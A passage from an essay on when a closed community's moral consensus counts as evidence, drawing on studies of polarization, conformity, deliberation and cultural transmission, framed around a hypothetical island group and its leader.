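Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent believers is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can clearly add evidence in at least one way, by choosing their leader well. If two hundred people compared several teachers before joining one, their choice is some evidence about the teacher, even if they have believed every word since. Members add little evidence this way if they were born into the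 group or joined for other reasons, as the islanders did when they joined a farm.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right, when many wrong answers were possible, probably knows something the novice does not. The novice can then extend some trust to people the proven expert has trained or recommends.

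Moral claims can seldom be checked in this way. But a closed group also makes ordinary predictions, and an outsider can use them to estimate how far its members depend on their leader. Suppose Ruth has made forty forecasts about harvests and prices, and half came true. If the other islanders accepted 18 of the 20 correct forecasts and 17 of the 20 wrong ones, their agreement multiplies the odds that a forecast is right by only about 1.06. If they had accepted only 6 of the wrong ones, it would multiply those odds by three. The estimate may not carry over to moral questions, since people who argue freely with Ruth about barley may defer to her about the family. But if they accept her mistakes even about barley, an outsider has little reason to treat their agreement as independent evidence on harder questions.

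### When knowledge is the best explanation

Miller looks at a community's agreement as a whole instead of adding up its members one by one, and he uses inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds chewed cheese and sees a hole under the cupboard concludes that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains all three. Miller argues that a consensus is likewise evidence for a claim if the best explanation of the consensus is that the members know the claim is true.

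In his account, a group's agreement can have three explanations other than knowledge. The members may be right by luck, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch. Their circumstances may have misled them all, through a shared prejudice or evidence that supports the wrong conclusion. Or they may have agreed for practical reasons, regardless of what is true.

Miller's example of agreement for practical reasons is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus statement, although they disagreed seriously about which doses were safe. According to the historical study Miller relies on, they hid their disagreement partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and partly because they thought the public could not cope with scientific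 uncertainty. Nobody had forced the geneticists to agree, and they knew far more about the subject than their readers did, but the united view they presented was not evidence about which doses were safe.

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of a group's agreement. One, which he calls social calibration, is that the members share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates endorsed terms such as "reproductive rights" but left each party free to interpret them. If the delegates agreed only on the wording, their agreement did not amount to shared knowledge.

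Another condition is apparent consilience of evidence. Several different kinds of evidence must seem to support the view, and the members must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller asks only for apparent consilience because experts have no single accepted way of weighing different kinds of evidence.

He adds social diversity because people with the same background or funder may produce evidence that only looks varied. Suppose epidemiologists and chemists separately find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Their agreement would be impressive if tobacco companies had not supported all the studies. To trust such a consensus, an outsider would want it to include researchers with no ties to the industry, and non-smokers as well as smokers. Diversity also offers some protection against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical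 trial.

People who hold a view for different reasons can still all be wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller points to three things that favoured this mistake: an influential 1954 paper against the theory that bacteria caused ulcers, a common belief that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies' profits from antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to show that they were responsible, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

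A group can meet Miller's conditions to varying degrees. One that fails them may still be right, but its agreement adds nothing to whatever reasons its members have.

### What carries over to a closed moral community

Miller developed his conditions for science, where researchers can compare a theory with experiments, but social calibration carries over to morality fairly well. A visitor could ask the islanders, separately, about cases they have never discussed, such as whether a father may sit with his own feverish child while a sicker child waits for a nurse. If their answers mostly match, they share a real principle, but if the answers vary widely, they agree on little more than the word "favouritism". Captured groups may also share a real principle, so this check can expose empty agreement but does little to tell reflection from capture.

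Apparent consilience is harder to apply because it is less clear what counts as moral evidence. Judgements about particular cases, general principles and the experience of living by a moral view can all support that view, but they can also conflict. On the island, the principle that every child matters equally might favour raising children in common, while the nurses notice that small children cry for their mothers at night. A group that recorded this conflict and tried to resolve it comes closer to Miller's condition than one that recorded only evidence in its favour. But if all the books come from one library, and one person leads every discussion of what the group has learned from daily life, the apparently separate kinds of evidence may have a common source, as the tobacco studies did.

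Closed groups lack social diversity most of all, because their members share their daily life and reading, and the people who disagreed most may have left. Some differences remain. Childless islanders without savings gain from the new view, while parents with savings give something up, so the parents' agreement deserves more weight. A visitor could also check whether people who arrived in different years, or who do different work, give different reasons. None of this controls for Ruth's influence, which reaches parents and childless members alike. Controlling for it would require people she doesn't influence, which is one reason to compare separate groups.

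So agreement in a closed group is usually weak evidence for a moral view. Agreement among sixty islanders may be no stronger evidence than agreement among a handful of independent judges, and if Ruth's influence explains it, it is no stronger evidence than Ruth's judgment alone.

### What discussion does to opinions

Discussion lets members examine one another's reasons, but experiments show that it can also push like-minded people further in the direction they already favoured, an effect called group polarization. In a well-known political example, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all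 three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

In a 2010 article on the experiment, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade and colleagues report that even members' anonymous statements of opinion became more alike as well as more extreme. So members were not just saying in public what others in the group wanted to hear.

The experiment is small, but it helps answer the outsider's question because it compares groups from two cities that started apart and moved further apart on the same issues. At least one city's groups must on average have moved away from the best position on each issue, wherever it lies, and both did if it lies between their starting positions. Yet agreement grew within the groups in both cities. An outsider who visited only Boulder, or only Colorado Springs, could not have told from the growing agreement whether the groups there were improving.

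Discussion does not always have this effect. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed deliberative polling, in which organisers recruit a random sample of the public and randomly assign them to small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk with a moderator present, and question panels of experts. They answer anonymous opinion questionnaires before and after.

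Researchers pooled the results of 21 of these polls, covering 5,736 participants, 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three possible distortions: members becoming more alike, groups becoming more extreme, and groups moving towards the initial opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members.

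They found little of any of these. Members became more alike in about 60% of cases, but the standard deviation of their opinions fell by only 0.013 on average. Groups became more extreme in 45% of cases, so they moved towards the middle slightly more often than away from it. They moved towards the views of advantaged members in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. This was so even though the average participant moved by about 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale.

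These averages are evidence against strong, systematic social pressure in the polls. They do not show that participants' views improved, since random changes in opinion would also produce averages near zero. The researchers infer from this pattern that people were weighing the merits, which is plausible given how much information participants received, but the averages do not show it directly.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some direct evidence that good arguments matter. It links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and notes that standard measures of polarization may miss the resulting patterns. But in a closed group, an argument can seem well reasoned because nobody present has heard the best reply.

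### Why only some groups polarize

The make-up of the groups probably explains much of the difference. If five of six people lean the same way, most of the arguments any of them hears will favour that side, even when equally good arguments exist for the other. Each person may respond sensibly to what the others say and still end up more extreme, because the group doesn't hear a fair sample of the arguments. People also like approval, and in a like-minded group they can win it by stating the common view a little more strongly than the last speaker. Random assignment weakens both effects, since it usually puts people who disagree together.

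Information from outside also helps. Sunstein (2000) attributes the lack of systematic polarization in Fishkin's groups to their setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims of fact and value on each issue. The task may also matter, because a group that must agree has a reason to give in to whichever side is ahead. Deliberative polls do not ask participants to reach a joint decision, and moderators discourage them from voting or announcing their final positions during the discussion. The pooled polls all have these features, so comparing them cannot show how much each feature contributes.

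Good information can have a large effect. Colorado Politics (2026) describes deliberations of Fishkin's in which Republican support for "forcing undocumented immigrants to return to home countries" fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, and in the discussions they learned that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. If this explains the shift, many of them changed a moral and political position because they had corrected a factual belief, which is what reflection should do. The shift also shows that the people who write the briefing materials have a lot of power. If the organisers had supplied false figures, they might have produced just as large a shift, and the participants would have been just as sincere.

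Closed groups mostly resemble the groups from Boulder and Colorado Springs. Their members tend to be like-minded, they provide their own reading material, and they often have to decide together how to live. Such a group is likely to become more uniform and more extreme whether or not it is reasoning well, so these changes are almost no evidence of reflection.

A change of opinion is more informative when it goes against the group's original leaning, as the islanders' did. Ordinary polarization would have strengthened their first opinion, so a visitor can nearly rule it out as the cause, but good arguments and Ruth's manipulation both remain possible. The same check would not help with a sect of lifelong pacifists who became stricter pacifists, because polarization could explain that change.

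### Do members' reasons fit their conclusions?

Members of a group may agree on a conclusion but disagree about the reasons for it, or have no real reasons at all. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to examine this, the Deliberative Reason Index. An outsider can use the index without judging whether the conclusion is good.

One of their cases was a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Participants sorted statements from "most agree" to "most disagree", including claims that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs and that the road gave quick access to remote areas. Surveys of this kind usually contain 20 to 40 statements. The participants also ranked five options, including closing the road, leaving it as it was and paving it.

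The researchers then compare every pair of participants, which makes 66 pairs in a group of twelve. For each pair, they calculate one correlation for how similarly the two people sorted the statements and another for how similarly they ranked the options. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings were the same, 0 means they were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite. The score is high when the two correlations are close across the pairs, meaning that people agree on what to do roughly as much as they agree on the issue.

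Two jurors with a correlation of 0.7 on both the statements and the options fit this pattern. So do two with a correlation of −0.3 on both, because they disagree about the road for reasons that both can recognise. A pair with 0.7 on the statements and −0.2 on the options does not fit, because they share most of their reasons but draw different conclusions. A group can therefore score well without reaching a consensus.

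Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums and found that it rose during deliberation in the vast majority. It rose most where organisers began with group building, which encouraged participants to adopt norms of good discussion. Complex issues made improvement harder, especially without group building. A later analysis added three Swiss forums, bringing the total to 22 forums and 427 participants. The average rise was 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect. The rise was statistically significant in 14 forums, and one forum showed a significant fall.

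Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should not raise the index, so an insincere or captured group should not score well just because its members agree. This is right if members conform only in their conclusions. Suppose two islanders' views on the underlying issues have a correlation of 0.2, but both rank the common fund first because everyone else does, so their rankings have a correlation of 0.95. The large gap between the two correlations lowers the score. An outsider can therefore use the index to detect a group that has adopted a slogan without the reasons for it.

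If Ruth has taught everyone the same arguments and conclusion, the test won't detect it, because both correlations will be near 1 for every pair and the island will get an almost perfect score. Members who privately disagree can get the same score by filling in the survey as they think Ruth would want. A high score in a unanimous group is therefore hardly evidence of reflection, though a low score is some evidence against it.

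The index is more useful when a group is still divided, or when an outsider can survey the group more than once. If members' rankings of the options converged years before their opinions about the underlying issues did, they may have accepted the conclusion first and learned to defend it later. Even then, their answers are weak evidence unless they can respond without anyone on the island finding out what they said.

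## Does the view hold when social pressure is lifted?

An outsider who can let members answer unobserved can also test whether they keep their view without pressure to agree. A moral view held for reasons should persist when nobody is listening, when nobody punishes dissent, and after newcomers who never felt the original pressure have replaced the founders. If only pressure sustained the view, it should weaken.

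Experiments only partly support this reasoning. The tests are fairly good at exposing conformity but much less effective at exposing capture, and a few would count against views that are worth keeping.

### What people say in private

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Many citizens had opposed them all along but waited for others to speak out first.

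For example, suppose ten members of a group privately reject its view. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will speak once two others have, another once three have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for nine. The first member speaks and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That member speaks second, a third and fourth follow, and soon all ten have spoken. Private opinion was the same in both cases, so an outsider who hears a single dissenter can't tell whether nine others privately agree.

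Researchers often look for hidden opinions with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Parents should put their own children first." If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.7, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has admitted to it. (Someone who agrees with all five does give themselves away.)

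The method needs far more people than most closed groups have. If the number of statements people agree with typically varies by about one from person to person, an estimate from sixty islanders has a margin of error of about 50 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points would take about 1,500 people. A secret ballot would be better on the island farm, since it gives an exact count if all sixty vote. But members who suspect that Ruth will see the slips will vote the way she wants.

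Private answers can show that members of a group have misjudged what the others think. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in sessions with other men from their own area. In anonymous answers, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, then offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

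Ruth deliberately caused this kind of mistake when she told each doubter that the others already agreed. A secret ballot in the first year would have exposed her, but one held after ten years would show sixty sincere believers, because people who at first only went along with the view have since come to hold it.

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much public agreement can be insincere. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line after hearing several planted participants give the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated this with 210 people in Switzerland, each facing five planted participants. Their subjects gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure of about 37%. Paying for correct answers lowered the error rate to 25%. When subjects responded to political statements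 instead, they conformed 38% of the time. The subjects were students and the payments were small, as Franzen and Mader acknowledge in PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023). The planted participants were also strangers with no power over the subjects, whereas members of a closed group may depend on one another for their homes and friends, and so have more to lose by disagreeing.

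Privacy removes much of this effect when the question is easy. In one of Asch's variations, the subject heard the wrong answers but wrote down his own, and errors fell by about two thirds. On harder questions, people seem to rely on others even when they are rewarded for accuracy. Franzen and Mader review an experiment in which 90 participants identified people from memory. A $20 reward for the most accurate participants cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Franzen and Mader also describe an early study in which Richard Crutchfield asked people whether they agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of those who judged alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of those who believed the rest of their group agreed. The answers were anonymous, so fear of the others' disapproval doesn't obviously explain the difference.

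This kind of influence can persist when a member is alone. A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people who judge together how far it moves settle on a common range. Sherif (1937) found that a member who later judged alone still saw the movement in terms of the group's range, even though the range was arbitrary and nobody had argued for it or punished anyone for departing from it.

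The private check is therefore weaker than it first appears. In the earlier illustration, only 10% of conforming groups would repeat their view in private, and passing raised the probability of reflection from 20% to 31%. If 40% of them would repeat it, because their members have absorbed the view, passing raises that probability only to 25%. Failing is more informative. At the same 40% rate, a group whose members disown the view in private has a 67% probability of being a conforming group.

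### Punishment by people who do not believe

Members who scold or shun a doubter may not believe the view they are defending. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that people sometimes punish dissent to prove that their own agreement is genuine. Someone who only pretends to agree worries that others can tell, and attacking a dissenter is a way to look like a true believer.

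Willer and colleagues held a wine tasting in which participants tried three samples from the same bottle, one of them spoiled with vinegar, according to The Christian Post's *Going Along With Popular Opinion*. Planted tasters praised the spoiled sample as the best, and half of the participants joined in. Willer and colleagues report that those who had given in then publicly criticised a lone taster who disagreed. They found the same pattern when people evaluated an academic text. In a third study, people who saw someone enforce a norm took this as a sign that the enforcer really supported the norm.

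An outsider is likely to make the same mistake as the people in that third study. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan summarise the argument that audiences regard enforcers of a norm as more sincere than bystanders, even though enforcers are more likely to have broken the norm in private. If that is right, harsh treatment of dissenters is poor evidence of conviction.

Willer and colleagues suspect that this happened at Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died by poison in November 1978. Jones had held repeated rehearsals in which members drank without knowing whether the drink was poisoned. When Christine Miller publicly argued against the mass suicide, many others turned on her, and by one report many earlier opponents of the plan were among the first to line up. Willer and colleagues say that nobody will ever know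 whether her critics were believers or were hiding their own doubts.

False enforcement also makes it harder to break a consensus that most members privately doubt. Agreement that rests only on a mistake about what others think can collapse once people learn the truth, and in Riyadh a single accurate figure was enough to change what some men did. But if members also punish one another for dissent, each doubter still faces a real penalty after learning that most of the others have doubts too.

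People who punish others to change their behaviour have less reason to do so as more people comply, but people who punish to look loyal always have a reason. So a visitor should be suspicious of a community that has almost no rule-breakers but keeps denouncing people. The inference is uncertain, because a group may have good reasons to stay vigilant. For example, a crew that carries fuel will severely punish even one sailor who lights a cigarette.

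If punishment ends, perhaps because a leader dies or a council abolishes fines, the visitor can see what people do next. But good practices can also fail without enforcement. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, describe an experiment in which everyone gained if all contributed to a common pot, but each person did better by holding back. Participants could choose a society that allowed members to punish those who held back, or one that did not. Only about a third chose the society with punishment at first, but by the end almost everyone had joined it.

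These participants had seen how each arrangement worked, and they chose the one with punishment. If punishment were then abolished, contributions would probably fall, but it would be wrong to infer that people had never believed in contributing. If the island's shared childcare broke down after the fines for missing a shift ended, the visitor should hold a secret ballot on whether to bring them back. Members who vote for fines they will have to pay themselves probably believe in the shared childcare.

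### Replacing the members

Another way to remove the original pressure is to wait until the people who felt it have gone. Jacobs and Campbell tried this in 1961 with the light that seems to move. In groups of two to four people, planted members claimed it moved about 15 or 16 inches, while people who judge alone usually say about four. After each round of estimates, one member left and a newcomer arrived, so real participants gradually replaced the planted ones and then one another. Mesoudi and Whiten report that significant traces of the false estimate lasted for about four or five of these "generations" after the last planted member left.

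A modest correction by each generation would produce a decline of roughly this speed. If each one keeps three quarters of the exaggeration it inherits, 12 inches shrinks to less than 3 after five generations and less than 1 after ten. According to *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014), Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot preserve an arbitrary belief when newcomers keep shifting it in a natural direction, so any belief that lasts must have some value of its own.

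The newcomers moved the groups from an unusual error to a common one, since the light never moves and four inches is also wrong. Newcomers to a moral community likewise bring the moral assumptions of the society they grew up in. If the community has corrected a mistake in those assumptions, newcomers will pull it back towards that mistake, and the better view could fade just as the false estimate did.

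How long a tradition lasts also depends on how far it departs from what newcomers would do on their own. MacNeil (1967), in *Power of Status in Norm Formation Under Differing Conditions of Group Solidarity*, reports that extremely arbitrary estimates of the light's movement either fail to take hold or are quickly abandoned, while moderately arbitrary ones may persist. In MacNeil and Sherif's 1976 study of the same question, the more exaggerated estimate died out faster. The outsider's test is therefore most likely to miss small distortions, and a patient manipulator might introduce a large change as a series of small ones.

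A view's difficulty also affects whether it lasts. In 1971 Weick and Gilfillan gave groups different starting strategies for solving a task. Caldwell and Eve report that newcomers passed on an effective strategy faithfully for several generations but soon abandoned a more complicated one. A demanding moral view, such as the view that people should give away most of their income, may die out for the same reason, whether or not it is correct.

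Real communities can also preserve arbitrary views in ways that the first laboratory groups could not. The sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated Jacobs and Campbell's experiment with instructions that emphasised participants' membership of an organisation. Mesoudi and Whiten report that newcomers then passed on the false estimate significantly more faithfully. MacNeil compares two small religious groups whose predictions of worldwide catastrophe had failed. The close-knit group kept its faith and carried on almost unaffected, while the looser one lost several members and soon disbanded. Since both predictions were false, the first group's survival is better evidence of its members' closeness than of the truth of its beliefs.

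Moral views may be unusually hard for newcomers to correct, because people seldom find out quickly whether a moral view works. Caldwell and Eve had participants in chains of five each build as tall a tower as possible from spaghetti and modelling clay, after seeing photographs of the two previous towers. The first photographs in each chain showed one of two designs that the experimenter had chosen. Some participants knew that only height affected their pay, while others believed that their tower also had to survive structural tests, which never took place. The third to fifth builders still followed the experimenter's design more than chance would predict in the chains that expected tests, but not in the others. One of the two designs produced clearly shorter towers, yet participants copied it about as much as the better one.

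Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Conservatism in Laboratory Microsocieties*, had found a similar effect in twenty chains of ten people. When they measured each tower immediately, later builders did steadily better. When the towers had to stand in front of a fan for five minutes before being measured, the designs within a chain were more alike, and there was only weak evidence of improvement. The islanders may have to wait twenty years to see how children raised in common turn out. If a view about the family survives several sets of newcomers, that is therefore weaker evidence in its favor than the same survival would be for a planting method.

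How a group teaches its newcomers might seem a better guide. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (2004), Baum, Richerson and colleagues had groups of four choose together between anagrams on red cards and blue cards. Each person earned 10 cents for a red one and 25 cents for a blue one, but a compulsory break followed every blue one. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations. An anagram took about a minute, so red paid roughly 10 cents a minute. Blue paid about 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute break, 8.3 with a two-minute break and 6.3 with a three-minute break.

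With three-minute breaks, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two-minute breaks the preference for red was less uniform, and with one-minute breaks the groups leaned weakly towards blue, since the difference in earnings was hard to notice. Members taught every newcomer. They made accurate statements about eight times as often as they used what Baum and colleagues call mythology, such as overstating the length of the break, and they used mythology about eight times as often as bare orders like "Just choose red."

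Myths were more common where the tradition was strong and correct, though an outsider might take them as a sign of a bad one. They made up about 10% of what newcomers heard with two- or three-minute breaks, and 4% when the breaks lasted one minute. Members may have exaggerated to persuade newcomers quickly. The moral equivalent might be a community that tells its children frightening stories about greed. A visitor who hears those stories learns little from them about whether the community's view of greed is right.

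More reassuringly, some groups let the newcomer see what happened when they chose the other colour, usually just once and at the start. This happened in 13 of 72 generations in the sessions with three-minute breaks. A moral community can sometimes do the same, for instance by letting a new family on the island keep its own household for a year before it decides. A manipulator would have less reason to allow such a trial, though one confident of the result might.

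Trying the alternative doesn't always change a group's choice. In two pilot sessions with two-minute breaks, groups chose only blue cards, which paid less. The experimenter eventually made them take some red cards, but the groups usually failed to notice that no break followed the red cards and immediately went back to blue.

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the newcomers, whereas a closed group usually chooses its own. If Ruth admits only applicants who already dislike inheritance, their agreement reflects her selection, and if most newcomers are children born on the island, it reflects their schooling. People who came for an unrelated reason, such as a nurse who took the job for the wages, would provide more useful evidence. The visitor should ask what each of them thought on arrival and count those who soon left, since a group can appear to convince every newcomer when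 the unconvinced ones have left.

### What former members believe

People who leave a closed group escape most of its rewards and punishments, though they may still have relatives inside. If they hold the group's view for years among people who find it absurd, conformity is a poor explanation, because the social pressure is now to give the view up. For example, if an islander returns to the mainland and still plans to leave her savings to a common fund despite her family's protests, she very probably believes in it.

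It means much less if leavers drop the view, because they are a biased sample. Suppose 40 of the 60 islanders hold the view for their own reasons and 20 merely go along with it. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second leave, only 4 of the 14 leavers believe in the view. A visitor who interviewed the leavers would find that 71% reject it and might conclude that social pressure sustains the view on the island, although two thirds of the original members were convinced. The departures also raise the share of islanders who are convinced from 67% of the original 60 to 78% of the remaining 46, though nobody has changed their mind.

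Some groups make the bias worse by driving out dissenters. MacNeil cites the Zuni, a close-knit Pueblo community in the American Southwest, where young men who came home from the Second World War with new ideas could not get them accepted. Those who persisted to the point of nonconformity had to leave. People who leave may also face a new pressure to conform, because their new neighbours are likely to welcome a story of deception and escape more warmly than a defence of the old life. Some former members will adjust their accounts to suit that audience.

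The fairest sample is people who left for reasons unrelated to the view, such as a sick parent or a job. They also help detect capture, which secret ballots do little to reveal. A private ballot on the island only records what Ruth's library has taught people, but someone who moves away will hear the replies she left out, often from people who believe them.

Even a few people who left for unrelated reasons can provide useful evidence. Suppose that after five years on the mainland, 60% of such people from a reflective group would still hold its view, but only 30% from a captured one. If four out of five still hold it, the odds that the group was reflective rather than captured rise about ninefold. This calculation assumes that each of the five kept or dropped the view independently. If they settled in the same town and meet every week to talk about the island, they are still a small closed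 group, and the visitor should count them as little more than one person.

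## Would a separate group reach the same view?

The visitor would learn more from a second community with its own leader and books than from any number of former islanders. Suppose seven other groups of sixty people, much like the islanders, settled on separate farms in the same year and never heard from one another. Ten years later, people on all eight farms think it is favouritism for parents to put their own children first.

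### What agreement between groups rules out

If each group settled the question by chance, with both answers equally likely, the first could go either way and each of the other seven would have a one in two chance of matching it. All eight would agree about once in 128 trials:

P(all eight agree by chance) = (1/2)^7 = 1/128

If eight reflective groups would all agree 60% of the time, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ (1/128), or about 77, in favor of reflection over drift. An outsider who had thought drift four times as likely as reflection would then think reflection about 19 times as likely as drift. Near-agreement is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would put at least seven of the eight groups on the same side 7% of the time, and at least six of them 29% of the time.

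But the two answers are seldom equally likely. Under drift, the chance that a view takes over a group equals the share of members who held it at the start. If nine in ten settlers arrived with the view, there is a 43% chance that all eight groups would keep it by luck. If only one in ten did, the chance of all eight adopting it would be one in 100 million. Nearly all the islanders started with the opposite view, so if seven similar groups ended up agreeing with them, the visitor could dismiss drift as the explanation.

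Agreement between groups can, however, be evidence of capture. Suppose Ruth chose the books for all eight farms, and all eight groups would accept the conclusion of her selection 90% of the time. Since reflective groups would all agree only 60% of the time, agreement now favours capture over reflection by three to two. A prejudice that all the settlers brought from the mainland could have the same effect. As with Condorcet's jurors, the value of agreement as evidence depends on how independent the groups are.

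Keeping the groups apart may not be enough. Anyone who manages a common fund has a reason to teach that people should leave their savings to it, so eight fund managers who had never met could each lead their farm to the same view. The visitor would learn more from a farm where nobody controls the money.

If the eight farms split four against four, local accidents probably decided the matter on each. People there may still have reflected, since careful people can reach different views when they meet the same arguments in a different order. But it would be odd for the visitor to adopt the islanders' view on their authority when equally thoughtful people on a nearby farm reject it.

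### Ten worlds and twenty issues

Researchers can put the same questions to many separate groups at once. Macy, Deri and colleagues did this with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans in two experiments, reported in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to ten "worlds" and asked whether they agreed with up to 20 statements. They chose subjects on which few people had firm opinions, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies.

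In eight of the worlds, participants saw which party had been more likely to agree with the statement so far, and each answer updated what the next person saw. In the two control worlds, participants answered without this information. No participant knew that other worlds existed.

The first experiment was a plain survey of 2,271 people. In the control worlds, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. In the other eight worlds, the average gap between the parties rose from about 10 percentage points to 29 among people who identified strongly with their party, and from 8 to 21 among the rest.

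Which party took which side was close to random. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in some worlds and less supportive in others. When Macy and colleagues compared the eight influence worlds two at a time, the parties had swapped sides 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In 20% of the comparisons, majorities in both parties had reversed their positions.

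The larger divisions were also less predictable. Most people would guess the opposite, since a wide gap between two parties looks like a sign of a deep difference in principle. In one world, most Republicans agreed with the statements about great books, obedience and gas engines, and most Democrats with those about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. A visitor could easily have invented a philosophy to explain each party's list, but would have had to invent a different one in another world, where the lists were different.

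The first ten people to answer had a large influence on how the parties split on a statement. The split among those ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the split among everyone who came later. The split in the control worlds, which reflects the appeal of the statement itself, predicted the later split less well (the paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another).

In the second experiment, 2,310 people competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Before predicting, they had to pick the best explanation for their own party's position. This weakened the effect of earlier answers, and 38% of predictions went against the trend participants had just seen. The control worlds now predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks drew people's attention to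 the content of the statements. If so, separate groups agree more when their members think about the question itself, which must be true for replication to be a sign of reflection.

The design came from Music Lab, an online experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people in parallel worlds downloaded songs by unfamiliar bands. Some of the biggest hits in one world were among the least popular songs in another. Van de Rijt later reanalyzed the data and found that the worlds were slowly converging on the tastes of people who had chosen without seeing others' choices. Each download of a good but neglected song moved it up the chart, which made the next person more likely to try it.

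Macy and colleagues deliberately blocked this kind of correction by showing which party was ahead but not by how much. They found no convergence, though they can't rule it out in a longer experiment. Seeing the size of the majority may also matter in closed groups. Members who know only that "we believe this" can't tell when someone else starts to doubt it, but if the group publishes the count from a secret ballot, each doubter can see how many others there are.

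These experiments don't show what long argument would do. The participants never spoke to one another or heard one another's reasons, and the most any of them could gain from an answer was a $100 prize. Ten years of discussion might reveal that a starting point was arbitrary, or it might give each side good reasons to stay where it was. Macy and colleagues expected that letting people talk would have strengthened the social influence.

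### Juries run twice

Juries argue, though only for hours or days. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* describes an experiment that reconvened the same jury on a similar case, with new pseudonyms so that members did not know they had met before. The legal news site JD Supra reports that the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected early remarks to lead the same jury to different decisions on different occasions.

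Repeated runs with the same people agreed partly because discussion tended to harden whatever the majority thought at the start, and the same people start with much the same majority each time. A group that begins with a shared mistake will therefore repeat it reliably, so running an emulated group again is a poor way to check for such mistakes.

Using different people is better. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully and colleagues, 2018) describes two three-day citizens' juries in Greater Manchester, each with 17 members. The organisers recruited both to resemble the population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and attitudes to privacy. Both juries had the same facilitators, heard the same five witnesses and considered the same question: should a health service body be allowed to build new records, with names removed, from patients'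 files for research and similar purposes?

The first jury voted yes by 17 to 0 and the second by 13 to 4. The juries also had to choose between letting patients opt out and asking them to opt in, and they preferred opting out by 16 to 1 and 12 to 5. The second jury was more cautious in both votes, but that may be due to chance in who was recruited to each jury. If four of the 34 people were always going to vote no on the first question, chance alone would put all four in the same jury about one time in ten.

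There was little to replicate on the main question, even though this looks like a successful replication, because both juries ended roughly where they began. In the questionnaires they filled in beforehand, none of the 34 jurors had said that the body should be forbidden to create the records.

The jurors' views on who should have access to the records are better evidence, because many people changed their minds. Support for giving access to officials who decide which health services to fund rose from 10 members to 15 in the first jury and from 7 to 17 in the second. Support for access by a drug company rose from 7 to 12 in one jury and from 5 to 10 in the other. Of the seven organisations on the list, four gained support in both juries, three gained it in only one, and none lost support in either.

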